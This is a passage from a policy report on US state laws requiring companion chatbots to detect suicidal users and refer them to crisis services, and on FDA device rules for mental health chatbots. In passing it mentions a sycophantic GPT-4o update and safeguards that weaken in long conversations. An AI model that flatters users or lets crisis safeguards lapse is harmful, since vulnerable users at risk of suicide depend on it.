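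Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one. A child can also sue for actual harm caused by a breach of the crisis, default-setting or content rules, but emotional harm must amount to serious distress. An earlier version of the bill allowed punitive damages. Industry groups led by the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill too prescriptive, according to the California Assembly analysis, but it passed the Senate 39 to 0 and the Assembly 64 to 4 (California State Senate).

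SB 1119 deletes SB 243's notices and break reminders for known minors. The deletion has no delayed start date, so children in California may be covered by neither SB 243's rules nor SB 1119's for the first half of 2027.

New York's legislature passed its own chatbot bill for minors in June 2026. MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* reported that Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of the year to decide on it. The New York State Senate's *General Business Law* now lists an article on "unsafe" companion features for minors, which suggests she has signed the bill. According to the law firm Fox Rothschild, the bill bars chatbots from replying to minors with emotional appeals or personal opinions. A chatbot that told a suicidal fifteen-year-old it was worried about them might break that rule.

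### The other states

The remaining laws impose the same duty to detect and refer. The table lists what some of them add, based on Tobey and colleagues, MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) and the side-by-side text in Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026).

| State | Takes effect | Additions to the crisis protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | In force | "Evidence-based methods" for measuring suicidal ideation |
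| Oregon | 1 January 2027 | Further intervention, based on clinical best practice, if the user keeps expressing suicidal thoughts |
| Washington | 1 January 2027 | Eating disorders; measures against content that encourages or describes self-harm |
| Colorado | 2027 | Escalation for repeated or severe signs of crisis |
| Georgia | 2027 | Escalation, as in Colorado; eating disorders |
| Connecticut, Rhode Island | 2027 | Threats of violence to others |

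These surveys list no such additions in Idaho, Iowa or Nebraska. Hawaii's law and SB 243 both require evidence-based methods, although Tobey and colleagues treat Hawaii's as the only such clause outside Oregon.

Connecticut also forbids offering minors a companion that could foreseeably engage in certain harmful interactions, including "offering mental health services", with narrow exceptions. Colorado's attorney general published draft rules on 11 August 2026.

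States differ most on users' right to sue. Oregon lets users sue for $1,000 per violation (Orrick's *2026 State Chatbot Laws* (2026)). Washington treats a violation as an unfair business practice, so an injured user can recover actual damages. A court can increase those damages up to threefold, but the increase can't exceed $25,000 (Mondaq). Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that the most restrictive of the bills it examined left enforcement to the attorney general alone.

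### Utah's defence for developers that file a policy

The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025), or HB 452, took effect on 7 May 2025, before any of these laws. It covers "mental health chatbots", which hold conversations like those between a therapist and a client and which people could reasonably believe will provide therapy or help with a mental health condition. Utah allows these chatbots, but their suppliers must disclose that they are AI, keep users' data private and follow limits on advertising, or face fines of up to $2,500 per violation.

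HB 452 does not compel anyone to have a crisis protocol. It offers a supplier a legal defence for writing a safety policy, filing it with the state's Division of Consumer Protection and following it. The policy must state the chatbot's purpose, abilities and limitations, and describe 15 procedures. Grouped by subject, these are the procedures by which the supplier:

- involves licensed therapists in development and review, and follows clinical best practices
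- tests the chatbot before release and regularly afterwards, to ensure that it poses no greater risk than a licensed therapist would, and arranges objective reviews
- identifies foreseeable harms, lets users report them, and records what it has done to prevent or reduce them
- assesses and responds to any risk of harm to the user or others, and responds "in real time to acute risk of physical harm"
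- gives users safety instructions and makes sure they understand that they are talking to AI, what it is for and what it cannot do
- puts users' mental health ahead of engagement and profit, prevents discrimination, and complies with privacy and consumer law

The supplier must also document matters such as the underlying models and the training data.

On paper, this describes safe crisis behaviour more fully than New York or SB 243 requires. However, the defence works only against claims under two subsections of Utah's professional licensing code, which deal with unlawful practice and unprofessional conduct. It would not help a company sued by a bereaved family.

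The supplier must also have complied with every requirement of its policy at the time of the alleged violation. A company that promised a human reviewer within ten minutes would lose the defence if the reviewer took eleven, so its lawyers will want it to promise as little as it can under the 15 headings. HB 452 does not require the division to approve or publish the policy, so companies face little pressure to promise more.

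### Whether a general-purpose assistant is a companion

California's definition probably covers ChatGPT, because ChatGPT gives human-like replies, can remember earlier conversations and can meet social needs, even if most people use it for something else. The exclusion for productivity tools covers only bots with no other use. Gluck also thinks the California and Washington definitions may cover multipurpose assistants, and Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) makes the same point about any definition based on conversational ability.

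New York's definition probably does not. OpenAI would say that it designed ChatGPT to answer questions and help with work, and that ChatGPT rarely asks emotional questions unprompted. The attorney general could reply that a product that remembers a user's troubles and discusses them every night simulates a relationship, whatever its maker intended. Oregon's similar definition raises the same dispute.

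The second part of the New York definition creates an awkward incentive to avoid follow-up questions about a user's safety. If a suicidal user changes the subject and the chatbot goes back to ask whether they are safe, that is an emotional question beyond a direct response. In the tests by Nepal and colleagues, the Claude models kept asking and Gemini 3.7 Flash mostly did not. One such question would not make an assistant a companion under the law, because the definition depends on the whole design, but a cautious lawyer would still prefer the model that doesn't ask.

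Laws in Colorado, Connecticut, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska cover any bot that "simulates human conversation and interaction", a definition that fits ChatGPT. But exemptions may exclude many of these bots, including the most widely used ones. Transformer found that every bill it examined except Georgia's had a carve-out for web applications that could exempt companies such as Meta and Google. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reported that technology companies were heavily involved in drafting many of the state bills, and that some of the 2026 laws exempt most of the popular chatbots.

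Utah's definition could cover an assistant that its maker never advertised for mental health, if a reasonable person would believe it can help with mental health. The assistant's conversations would also have to resemble therapy, and most conversations with ChatGPT do not.

### The same message in different states

The adult who tells a chatbot that they have a plan to end their life is in Illinois, which is not one of the twelve states with these laws. Other states' laws may still help them, because a company that has built a referral notice for California has little reason to turn it off elsewhere.

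If the adult were in New York, a companion chatbot such as Replika would have to detect the statement and show a referral. ChatGPT would probably have no such duty, although it would almost certainly give the referral. In California both products would probably have to provide one, and if either failed to and the user came to harm, the user could sue.

If the user then writes that they don't want to call anyone and still intend to kill themselves, California's SB 243 does not clearly require anything beyond the notice already given. From January 2027, Oregon will require companion chatbots to provide "additional intervention" in this situation. Gluck notes that the law does not define the term, so it could mean a repeated referral or a much more active role.

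After July 2027, an operator that judged a suicide threat from a sixteen-year-old in California to be credible and imminent would have to offer the user a direct connection to a helpline or notify a linked parent. ChatGPT already alerts parents who have linked their accounts, so the new duty would matter more for companion products.

### What clinicians do after the referral

A clinician who learns that someone is considering suicide usually asks whether they have a plan and intend to act on it. The two then work out how the person can stay safe over the coming hours and days, and the clinician arranges a follow-up. The clinician may also give the person a crisis line number, but this is rarely the only response.

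Legislators can define a referral in one sentence, and an investigator with a test account can check for it in minutes. The other steps are much harder to write into law. Judging how well a chatbot asked about a suicide plan requires reading the whole conversation, and two clinicians might disagree. Investigators could count messages to check whether a chatbot stayed in the conversation, but OpenAI has acknowledged that safeguards can weaken in long exchanges. Following up means contacting someone after they have closed the app.

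California's requirement of "evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation" could be read to mean that a chatbot must ask users directly about suicidal thoughts, as clinicians' questionnaires do. A company will probably prefer to show that its classifier agrees with clinicians' ratings of the same messages. That method would also be evidence-based, and users would notice no change in the chatbot.

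Some of SB 1119's other rules depart from clinical practice. Its default settings end a child's session after one hour, with no exception for a crisis, and turn off push notifications, so a check-in the next morning might not arrive. Operators must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from encouraging a child to rely on it for emotional support or trying to treat the child's mental health. These rules are sensible in ordinary use, but together they make it safer for a company to give the referral and end the conversation than to keep a frightened teenager talking.

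### A scripted referral as the legal minimum

Critics of these laws can argue that they reward referrals, which Nepal and colleagues found current models already make almost every time. A referral also does not guarantee safety. After the family of a Florida man who had died by suicide sued Google in March 2026, the company said that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline, NPR reports.

California's annual count of referrals makes the problem worse, because wrongly flagging more users raises the count. The hypothetical classifier described earlier flagged 11,335 of a million users, of whom 1,350 were at risk. If it wrongly flagged 2% of the users who are not at risk instead of 1%, it would flag 21,320 people. The company's reported referrals would rise by 88%, but no more people at risk would be reached. SB 243 limits the report to the count and the company's protocols, so it will not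 include how many people used the chatbot or how many contacted the crisis service after a referral.

Because a notice costs almost nothing, these laws encourage companies to show it at the slightest sign of suicidal thoughts. Users who see it too often may learn to ignore it. A duty to have staff review each flag would instead encourage companies to flag less often.

For companion chatbots, a legal minimum is still better than none. In tests by Brewster and colleagues, they seldom named a specific source of help, so many would have to change to meet it. A minimum also binds companies that would otherwise drop referrals to save money or keep users talking. Under the New York and California laws, the referral is only part of a protocol, so a court could still require more.

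The objection is mostly right about general-purpose assistants. Oregon's law tries to cover the later replies, but it defers to "clinical best practices", which clinicians have not yet established for a chatbot whose user has declined help.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

Congress can *preempt* these state laws by passing a federal law that displaces them, and the technology industry has asked it to. Axios (2025) reported in June 2025 that Congress was considering a national moratorium on state AI rules while SB 243 was moving through California's legislature. State Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote SB 243, said of the moratorium that he couldn't think of a "more irresponsible or stupid thing to do". The following month, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

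President Trump then signed an executive order in December 2025 that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that they burden interstate commerce or violate the First Amendment. The order also threatened to withhold federal money from states with onerous rules. As the law firm Nelson Mullins points out, the order cannot override state laws the way an Act of Congress can. State chatbot laws stay in force unless a court strikes them down.

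The order directed officials to draft a federal law that would preempt state AI laws, but told them not to propose preempting child safety protections. This exception applies only to the proposal, so it does not stop the task force from suing over a state law that protects children, though such a suit would be politically awkward.

As of December 2026, Congress has not passed a law that overrides state chatbot rules. WilmerHale reports that the administration still opposes heavy regulation, and that the heads of leading AI companies met Trump in Washington at the end of September to endorse a federal approach based on self-regulation.

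If Congress preempted state AI laws with an exception for children, SB 1119 would probably survive. New York's companion law and the main duties in SB 243 would be more likely to be preempted, because they protect users of every age. States could keep the parts that apply to minors, but an adult with a plan to end their life would again depend on whatever the company had chosen to do.

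## Intended use: when a chatbot counts as a medical device

State chatbot laws depend on the service a chatbot offers or how it converses, while federal device law depends on its *intended use*, the purpose its maker gives it. A chatbot that counts as a medical device generally needs FDA review before sale, with evidence that it is safe and effective. Other chatbots need neither the review nor the evidence, even if they give a suicidal user the same replies.

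### The definition and what Congress took out of it

The FDA's *Generative Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Digital Mental Health Medical Devices* (2025), a briefing for the agency's outside advisers, gives the legal definition of a medical device. An instrument, machine or similar article is a device if it is intended to diagnose "disease or other conditions", to cure, mitigate, treat or prevent disease, or to affect the structure or a function of the body. Regulators use the term *software as a medical device* for software that meets this definition and is not part of a hardware device.

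The definition applies whether or not the product works, so a chatbot that its maker sells as a treatment for depression is a device even if it has no effect on depression.

In December 2016, Congress excluded five kinds of software function. Slides from the FDA list them, and three concern hospital administration, patient records, and the storage or display of data. The other two matter for mental health:

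- **Wellness software** encourages healthy living and has nothing to do with diagnosing, treating or preventing any illness.
- **Clinical decision support** advises health professionals, who must be able to check the basis for the advice.

Both exclusions depend on what the maker intends the software to do, so a change in intended use can change whether the law covers a chatbot. The FDA also assesses each software function separately, so one app can contain a device alongside features that are not devices.

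### How the FDA works out a maker's purpose

The regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA can infer that intent from labels, advertisements and other statements, from the product's design, and from how the maker distributes it. The maker's knowledge that people use the product for an unadvertised purpose can also be evidence.

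When the FDA revised this regulation, some commenters asked it to count only promotional claims as evidence of intended use. The agency refused because makers could then escape regulation by leaving claims out or making false ones (Federal Register, 2021). It cited a case in which a jury convicted sellers of synthetic marijuana who had labelled the product as incense and "not for human consumption". In a 1992 case, a court found that latex gloves were medical devices although their manufacturer denied it, partly because the only customer bought them for medical use. A product's name can also be evidence, and the FDA gives the example of a device called "CardioCalm". A chatbot character called "Psychologist" would presumably count against its maker in the same way.

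A disclaimer such as "this app is not a substitute for therapy" helps a maker argue that its chatbot is not a medical device if the maker's other conduct is consistent with it. The disclaimer helps much less if the maker uses the system prompt to instruct the model to deliver an eight-week treatment for depression. Users never see that prompt, but it is part of the product's design.

These precedents are weaker against chatbots than they look, because most involve products that obviously affect the body and that few people bought for their stated purpose, such as the incense. Many users of a chatbot sold for stress are simply stressed, so its maker's description is at least partly true.

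### One app under four descriptions

The FDA's 6 January guidance, *General Wellness* (2026), gives examples of acceptable and unacceptable claims. The table applies these examples, and two policies from the 2025 briefing, to a chatbot that coaches people through anxious moments.

| What the maker offers | Status |
|---|---|
| Help with relaxing and managing stress | Not a device |
| Healthy habits that "may help living well with anxiety" | Possibly a device, but the FDA does not intend to check if the product is low-risk |
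| A "skill of the day" for people with a diagnosed psychiatric condition | Device under *enforcement discretion*: the FDA has announced that it will not enforce the requirements |
| Help with treating an anxiety disorder | Device, and the FDA enforces the requirements |

Whether an app is a medical device depends on what its maker claims it is for. An app described as "for stress" is not a device, but it would become one if the maker described it as "for anxiety disorder", even with no change to the code.

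The second description works only if the maker ties the benefit to a healthy lifestyle and that link is generally accepted. The guidance does not mention depression or suicide, but a maker could probably make the same kind of claim about depression by promoting sleep and exercise.

The third changes what the app offers as well as the wording. The FDA also uses enforcement discretion for software that gives people recovering from addiction educational information, reminders or motivational guidance. It considers these functions low-risk, which is plausible when the app picks from a fixed list of techniques. It is less clear that a chatbot qualifies if it generates its advice during the conversation. The FDA's *Total Product Lifecycle Considerations for Generative AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) gives the example of an app that reports known interactions between herbs and drugs. A generative version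 might start directing patients to a different treatment, which would go beyond its intended use.

A chatbot for stress can drift in the same way if it tells a user that they have generalised anxiety disorder and proposes a treatment plan. The wellness guidance disqualifies products whose "user interface, or functionality" includes treatment guidance or references to specific diseases, and a chatbot's replies are most of its interface. That list follows a passage about wearable sensors, so the FDA may not have had conversation in mind. Even so, a careful maker would train its model not to diagnose anyone, which would change the chatbot's behaviour but not how it responds to a crisis.

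The FDA could argue that no chatbot that talks to suicidal people is low-risk. That argument might work against an app for "living well with anxiety", but probably not against one for stress. The FDA's guidance excludes any technology that may endanger users unless "specific regulatory controls" apply, and its examples include lasers and implants. But Congress attached no such condition to wellness software. Covington's *FDA Issues Revised Guidance on General Wellness Products* (2026) points out that the statute itself excludes that software from the definition of a medical device, while other wellness products depend on the agency's discretion.

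### A general-purpose assistant

ChatGPT is probably not a medical device, even when someone talks to it every night about their depression as they might to a therapist, because OpenAI offers it for almost any subject and does not claim that it treats a disorder. The FDA's 2024 briefing takes a similar view of foundation models, the general models that many products run on. Their developers generally do not intend them as devices, although a company can build a device on top of one.

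The FDA could, however, use OpenAI's knowledge that people in crisis use ChatGPT as evidence of intended use. OpenAI has published an estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal planning. The regulation protects some makers who merely know about an unapproved use, but only when the FDA has already authorised or exempted the device and the use is by health care providers. ChatGPT is not such a device, and most people who confide in it are not clinicians. Still, a court might not find OpenAI's knowledge sufficient, because the glove manufacturer had one customer with one use, while people use ChatGPT for almost everything.

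OpenAI's work with clinicians to improve ChatGPT's replies should not count as evidence that the company intends a medical use. The FDA has said that if a drug maker sends doctors extra safety warnings about an unapproved use, the agency does not treat the warnings as evidence that the maker intends that use. Crisis safeguards are similar, since they reduce harm from a use that the company does not promote. The analogy is untested, though, and a company's lawyers may still worry that regulators will treat safeguards as evidence of intent.

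An assistant whose maker advertises it for health uses may be a device, depending on what the maker promises. "Get help with sleep and stress" stays within the wellness exclusion, but "Find out whether you have depression and how to treat it" falls outside it because it offers a particular person a diagnosis and treatment advice. The 2024 briefing lists software that gives patients such advice among the devices on which the FDA focuses its oversight. An advertisement offering general information about depression would be harder to classify.

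The exclusion for clinical decision support covers only software for professionals, so it would not apply to the assistant that promises a diagnosis. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA's January guidance on such software still does not address tools for patients. The company might limit the problem by making its medical claims only about a separate health feature, which could be a device without the rest of the assistant becoming one.

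### A classifier that flags suicide risk

The same classifier can be a medical device in one product and not in another. The FDA has shown no sign of treating it as a device inside ChatGPT or Ash, where it triggers a banner. The deciding fact is that the developer uses the classifier to make its own product safer and does not offer to assess anyone's mental health.

The legal position is not fully settled. The definition of a device includes diagnosing "other conditions", and the FDA has not explained in its guidance whether suicidal intent is one. For its 2025 advisory meeting, the agency defined mental health devices to include psychiatric products that increase a patient's access to mental health professionals. A broad reading of that definition could include a classifier that leads to a referral.

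Suppose a company sells the classifier to a clinic, where it moves worrying messages to the top of a therapist's inbox. The company would want to use the exclusion for clinical decision support. Haynes Boone's *A New Era for Clinical Decision Support Software* sets out the relevant conditions: the software must support a professional's decisions about preventing, diagnosing or treating a disease or condition, and the professional must be able to review the basis for each recommendation instead of relying mainly on the software. A risk score alone would fail, but a flag that shows the therapist the client's own words has a better chance.

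Even the better version probably remains a device if it is used for urgent decisions. According to Covington, the FDA's position is that a professional might not be able to independently review the reasoning of software used for time-critical decisions. The agency has not defined "time-critical". Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes an example from the guidance in which software that predicts a cardiovascular event within the next 24 hours remains a device. A tool that identifies clients who may attempt suicide tonight is very similar to that software.

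A tool that estimated the same clients' risk over several years would be easier to defend. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) reports that the FDA will use enforcement discretion for some risk scores, including one that predicts cardiovascular events from test results, lifestyle and demographic information. The clinic's classifier is therefore judged by how soon the therapist has to act. The FDA considers urgency because a therapist in a hurry is more likely to trust a wrong score, but this means the version most useful in a crisis faces the most regulation. As with Illinois's ban on detecting mental states, the stricter rule applies to the clinic and not to ChatGPT.

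### Changing the wording and leaving the chatbot alone

For most developers, the cheapest response to device law is to avoid medical claims. For example, a company that sells a chatbot to treat anxiety disorder might respond to an FDA warning by changing "treats anxiety disorder" to "helps you manage stress" and training the model not to name disorders. The chatbot would then very probably fall outside device law. A user who says they plan to end their life would still get the same reply as before, and the FDA would never have assessed it. Earkick changed its wording in a similar way after Illinois passed its ban.

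The 2025 briefing cites estimates of tens of thousands of apps for monitoring and supporting mental health, most of which the FDA has not reviewed. At the time, the agency had authorised fewer than twenty digital mental health devices. The FDA acknowledges that users may not know the difference between reviewed and unreviewed products, and it warns in its wellness guidance that being covered by the policy does not show that a product is safe or effective.

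The FDA could consider more than the new wording, since under its own regulation intended use does not depend only on claims. But it has announced that it does not intend to examine low-risk wellness products to see whether they are devices. A company that makes modest claims therefore runs little risk that anyone will compare them with its chatbot's system prompt. The main reason to claim more is that some payments depend on device status.

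Avoiding medical claims could even make a chatbot respond worse in a crisis. The wellness guidance allows a notice that seeing a health professional may be helpful, as long as the notice does not name a condition or become ongoing monitoring of one. A product is disqualified if its prompts recommend "specific clinical action" or if its maker intends it to screen for or monitor a condition.

The FDA is very unlikely to pursue an app for showing the 988 number, so a lawyer applying these rules to a chatbot would be comfortable with a referral. The lawyer would be nervous about anything more, because asking about a suicide plan, rating the danger and checking in the next day all look like screening and monitoring. The crisis-protocol laws require at least a referral, and device law gives the maker of a wellness app a reason to do no more than that.

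### Claims or foreseeable use

There are still good reasons to base device status on a company's claims. A company can tell from its own advertisements whether its product counts as a device, but it cannot control what millions of people do with that product. FDA Law Blog's *Proposed Changes to the Device Intended Use Regulation* (2017), a post about doctors using devices for unapproved purposes, argued that the FDA could never oversee every use of every device because the necessary knowledge is too dispersed. Some commenters on the 2021 rule feared that counting design as evidence of intended use would discourage products with many uses. The FDA replied that it had long considered design without hindering innovation, but few products have as many uses as a general-purpose assistant.

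Several commenters objected on free speech grounds that the FDA was using truthful statements against the companies that made them. The agency answered that a statement can be evidence of intent without itself being illegal, and the courts have mostly agreed. That answer covers advertisements but not chatbots, whose product is conversation. If the subjects users raise could turn a chatbot into a device, the FDA would in effect decide which subjects a chatbot may discuss without its approval. A test based on the maker's claims avoids this problem.

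The alternative is to count any use that a maker could foresee. Supporters can cite a 1976 House report on the device law, which allows the government to consider a product's use in deciding whether it is a device. The present regulation is narrower but already counts uses that the maker knows about. According to RAPS's *FDA Finalizes Long-Awaited Intended Use Rule*, drug and biotech groups petitioned to have the clauses on known use deleted, which the FDA had rarely enforced, but the agency kept the principle.

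Changing the test from known to foreseeable use would make little difference for OpenAI, which already knows that suicidal people use its chatbot. It would matter more for a company that has never counted its suicidal users, because the company would no longer have a reason to avoid finding out about them.

Foreseeable use alone is too broad a test. Depressed people will predictably use meditation timers, diaries and search engines, and requiring clinical trials of all of them would be absurd. A workable test would also have to depend on whether the product's design serves the medical use, for example through a therapist character or a structured course of treatment. The FDA can already consider both design and known use, so in the clearest cases it may mainly need to be willing to enforce its existing regulation, rather than write a new one. A company could still challenge that enforcement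 in court, and the Supreme Court declined in 2000 to decide whether evidence of intended use must come from a maker's claims.

The FDA has not said how it will treat general-purpose assistants. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper on generative AI devices, which proposes to rate risk by how independently the software acts and how much harm a wrong output could do. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the paper does not settle whether a particular function is a device. The FDA's web page for the paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is not guidance and does not change policy.

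The comment period closed on 19 October, with more than 500 comments submitted, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce supported rating risk in this way but asked the FDA not to call software a "device" if it falls outside the statutory definition (*Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework*, 2026). Covington warns that formal policy could take months or years. The FDA published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the main guidance came years later.

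## What FDA review asks of a mental health chatbot

A company that sells its chatbot as a treatment for depression has made it a medical device, and the evidence it then owes the FDA depends on the device's class. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025) describes three classes:

- **Class I** devices carry the lowest risk. Their makers must follow general rules, such as registering the product and reporting injuries, but most need no review before sale.
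- **Class II** devices carry moderate risk and usually have to meet *special controls* as well, which are requirements that the FDA writes for one type of device. The maker usually files a 510(k), a submission showing that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale.
- **Class III** devices carry the highest risk. Each needs premarket approval, for which the maker must prove safety and effectiveness independently of any earlier product.

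If a new kind of device has no earlier product to match and its risk is low or moderate, the maker can use the *De Novo* route, in which the FDA reviews the device and creates a category for it, normally with special controls. Later makers can then file a 510(k) that compares their product with the first one. The first company therefore bears most of the cost of working out what evidence is needed, and its competitors benefit.

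### The existing category for computerised therapy

In 2017 the FDA used its De Novo pathway for reSET, an app for people with substance use disorders. The resulting device category now covers psychiatric disorders generally. Innolitics' *21 CFR 882.5801* defines it as a prescription-only device that delivers a computerised version of behavioural therapy for a specific condition, to supplement clinician-supervised outpatient treatment.

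The special controls include clinical data, software testing and a hazard analysis. Pamela Scott, who leads the FDA's psychiatry devices team, said the clinical data typically come from double-blind randomised trials, usually with a placebo, because many people in psychiatric trials improve on one. The regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Computerized behavioral therapy device for psychiatric disorders*, also requires the label to warn that the device is not a standalone therapy and does not replace the patient's medication.

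Scott (2025), in *FDA Perspective*, listed reSET and reSET-O among the products in this category. reSET-O helps keep people with opioid use disorder in treatment. Across all categories, the FDA has authorised digital devices for conditions including insomnia, anxiety disorders, ADHD and several forms of depression, but none of them used AI as of November 2025.

Apps authorised by the FDA respond to a crisis very simply. Rejoyn, which the FDA cleared in 2024 for adults taking antidepressants, consists of exercises and short lessons. It tells patients who think of harming themselves to contact a health professional, call 911 or go to an emergency room, and warns them that it cannot alert their clinician. An authorised treatment for depression can do less for a suicidal user than ChatGPT does. The FDA accepts this because the patient already has a clinician, who is supposed to handle the crisis.

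An open-ended chatbot does not fit this category. A label saying that the product is not a standalone therapy would be false if the maker intends it for people who have no therapist. The maker would also struggle to show that the chatbot is equivalent to reSET, because reviewers can read every lesson in a fixed course, but a generative model writes something new for each patient. The first such chatbot would probably need a De Novo request, or premarket approval if the FDA judged the risk to be high.

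By December 2026 there was no public sign that the FDA had authorised a mental health chatbot. In December 2025 the agency did clear UpDoc, a product outside mental health in which patients talk to a language model. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, UpDoc's maker succeeded by using a fixed protocol to make the decision and the model only for the conversation around it. That approach is hard to copy in therapy because the conversation is the treatment.

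Accounts of the market conflict. MedTech Dive reported after August 2026 that no device on sale used generative AI "in a regulated way", which is hard to reconcile with UpDoc's clearance. Innolitics' *Early Lessons on What It Takes* (2026) describes Unpacked, a generative product from the mental health company Limbic, as already doing substantial clinical work in the United States. But Unpacked works under a clinician who receives live safety alerts, so it does not treat patients alone either.

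### The products the FDA put to its advisers

On 6 November 2025 the FDA asked its Digital Health Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts whose advice does not bind the agency, about a hypothetical product. The FDA's *24 Hour Summary of the Digital Health Advisory Committee* (2025) describes a patient with major depression who has repeatedly refused therapy but is willing to try software. A clinician prescribes a chatbot that imitates a human therapist, and the patient uses it alone at home.

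The FDA then asked about three extensions:

1. selling the chatbot over the counter to people who already have a diagnosis of depression
2. letting it diagnose and treat depression with no clinician involved
3. letting it do the same for several conditions "related to sadness"

The FDA also asked how the answers would change for patients aged 21 or under. Craven (2025), in *FDA questions on genAI-enabled chatbots raise concerns from expert panel*, reported that panel members seemed shocked and at times lost for words. One member, Philip Rutherford of the National Council for Mental Wellbeing, asked whether he was too risk averse or whether the over-the-counter scenario was "inherently risky".

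### What a trial would have to show

Much of the committee's advice concerned the comparison group. Many trials of mental health apps compare users with people on a waiting list, who know they are getting nothing. In the FDA transcript *Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), the neurologist Ray Dorsey said this comparison overstates how well a product works. He suggested giving the control group a basic app with wellness advice, so that participants might not know which version they had. The psychiatrist John Torous suggested several comparisons, including a chatbot that talks about the weather. If patients improved as much with that chatbot as with the therapy chatbot, something other than the therapy would be helping them.

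Members also wanted trials to measure more than scores on the PHQ-9, a nine-item depression questionnaire. They proposed adding daily functioning, physical activity, social isolation and signs of psychosis. Dorsey recommended testing the chatbot with a clinician overseeing it before testing it without one.

Committee members agreed less about who should take part in trials. Jessica Jackson, a psychologist at Mental Health America, wanted to exclude as few people as possible, because those whom trials usually leave out are often the ones who will use the product. The psychiatrist Wayne Goodman would have excluded people with suicidal thoughts from a product that diagnoses and treats depression by itself.

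Goodman's rule protects participants, but a trial without suicidal participants can hardly measure the chatbot's false-negative rate, the share of real emergencies that it misses. The committee asked for that rate, and it is the evidence that matters most in a crisis. Under Dorsey's staged approach, however, suicidal patients could take part in the first stage while clinicians watch, and the developer could count how many emergencies the software would have missed by itself.

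Even a large trial would provide little information about deaths. If each participant has a probability *p* of dying by suicide during the trial, the chance that none of *n* participants does so is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5% when *p* is roughly 3/*n*. A trial of 300 people with no deaths is therefore compatible with a true rate of 1%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 people. Torous wanted the FDA to "assume the worst case scenario" and require proof otherwise for each chatbot. No affordable trial could provide that proof for suicide itself, so the FDA would have to rely on indirect measures such as missed emergencies.

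### Suicide risk and human help

The committee's advice on crises goes further than the state crisis-protocol laws. Melissa Clarkson, the consumer representative, imagined using the product herself and said that a sudden instruction to "Call some hotline" might not suit her state of mind. She wanted patients to agree on a plan with their clinician beforehand. Jackson wanted a button that reaches a human with a single tap, with responders provided or paid for by the developer instead of publicly funded lines. Clarkson asked whether pressing the button would cost the patient a $20 copayment.

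Jackson also warned that a chatbot that screens only for suicidal statements might miss self-injury or distress expressed in slang. She added that a chatbot could help people who wait a long time for a crisis line to answer. The committee counted this as a benefit, though it depends on the chatbot being safe to use during the wait.

"A clinician in the loop" could mean little in practice. Torous warned of "tokenism where one provider has 5 million patients" and watches a dashboard. Brooke Trainum of the American Psychiatric Association said clinicians often ignore frequent alerts, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025). A useful rule would therefore have to limit the number of patients per clinician, but the committee did not propose a limit.

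### Selling it without a prescription

Committee members regarded all three over-the-counter products as much riskier than the prescription one. For people who already have a diagnosis, Goodman would consider such a product only for mild depression (a PHQ-9 score below 10). Omer Liran, a psychiatrist, objected that the chatbot would not call 911 if a user might harm themselves, so the patient would have to seek help alone. Dorsey wanted years of safety data from thousands of people. The committee also suggested trials showing that the chatbot performs as well unsupervised as it does with a human involved.

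A chatbot that diagnoses depression would have to detect suicidal thoughts, judge severity and rule out physical causes such as thyroid disease. The committee concluded that current AI could not do this reliably. It considered the third extension the riskiest because a chatbot that covers more conditions can make more kinds of mistakes.

For children and adolescents, members supported at most a prescribed product with continuous clinical oversight and large trials of its own.

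One remark by Jackson shows how easily a company could avoid these requirements. She was not ready to accept automated therapy over the counter, but thought the product might be a wellness app if the maker removed the word "therapy". The FDA's approach to intended use might well support that view.

### After launch

A chatbot can change after the FDA has reviewed it. Liran gave the example of the sycophantic GPT-4o update, which a therapy company that always used OpenAI's latest model would have passed on to its patients. Torous described such a product as two products, a language model and the layer another company builds around it, either of which can change.

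The FDA already allows for planned changes through a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes the changes a device maker may make without a new submission and how the maker will test them. This works less well when the company that supplies the model makes a change the device maker did not plan.

The committee wanted makers to track declining performance, excessive use and harm. Clarkson asked who would receive reports of harm, because she feared that a company or health system would hold back reports the FDA should see. Thomas Maddox, a cardiologist, worried that with so many demands "nobody's ever going to make it through the approval process". He suggested postponing some of them until after launch, for example by having companies collect fuller data on 10% of their cases each year.

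### The August 2026 discussion paper

The FDA took up Maddox's kind of compromise in its discussion paper of 18 August 2026, which is neither guidance nor a proposed rule. The FDA has not said whether it has the legal authority to do what the paper describes. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) gives a detailed account. Innolitics, a consultancy that takes such products through FDA review, has long lobbied for some of the ideas in the FDA's paper.

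The paper ranks risk on two scales. The first is how independently the software acts. At the lowest level, it gives information that does not direct anyone. At the next, it gives information that pushes the user towards an action. Above that, it acts under a clinician's supervision, and at the highest level it acts alone. The second scale is how much harm a wrong output could do. Advice on treating poison ivy ranks low on this scale and advice on whether chest pain needs an emergency room ranks high, though both are only information.

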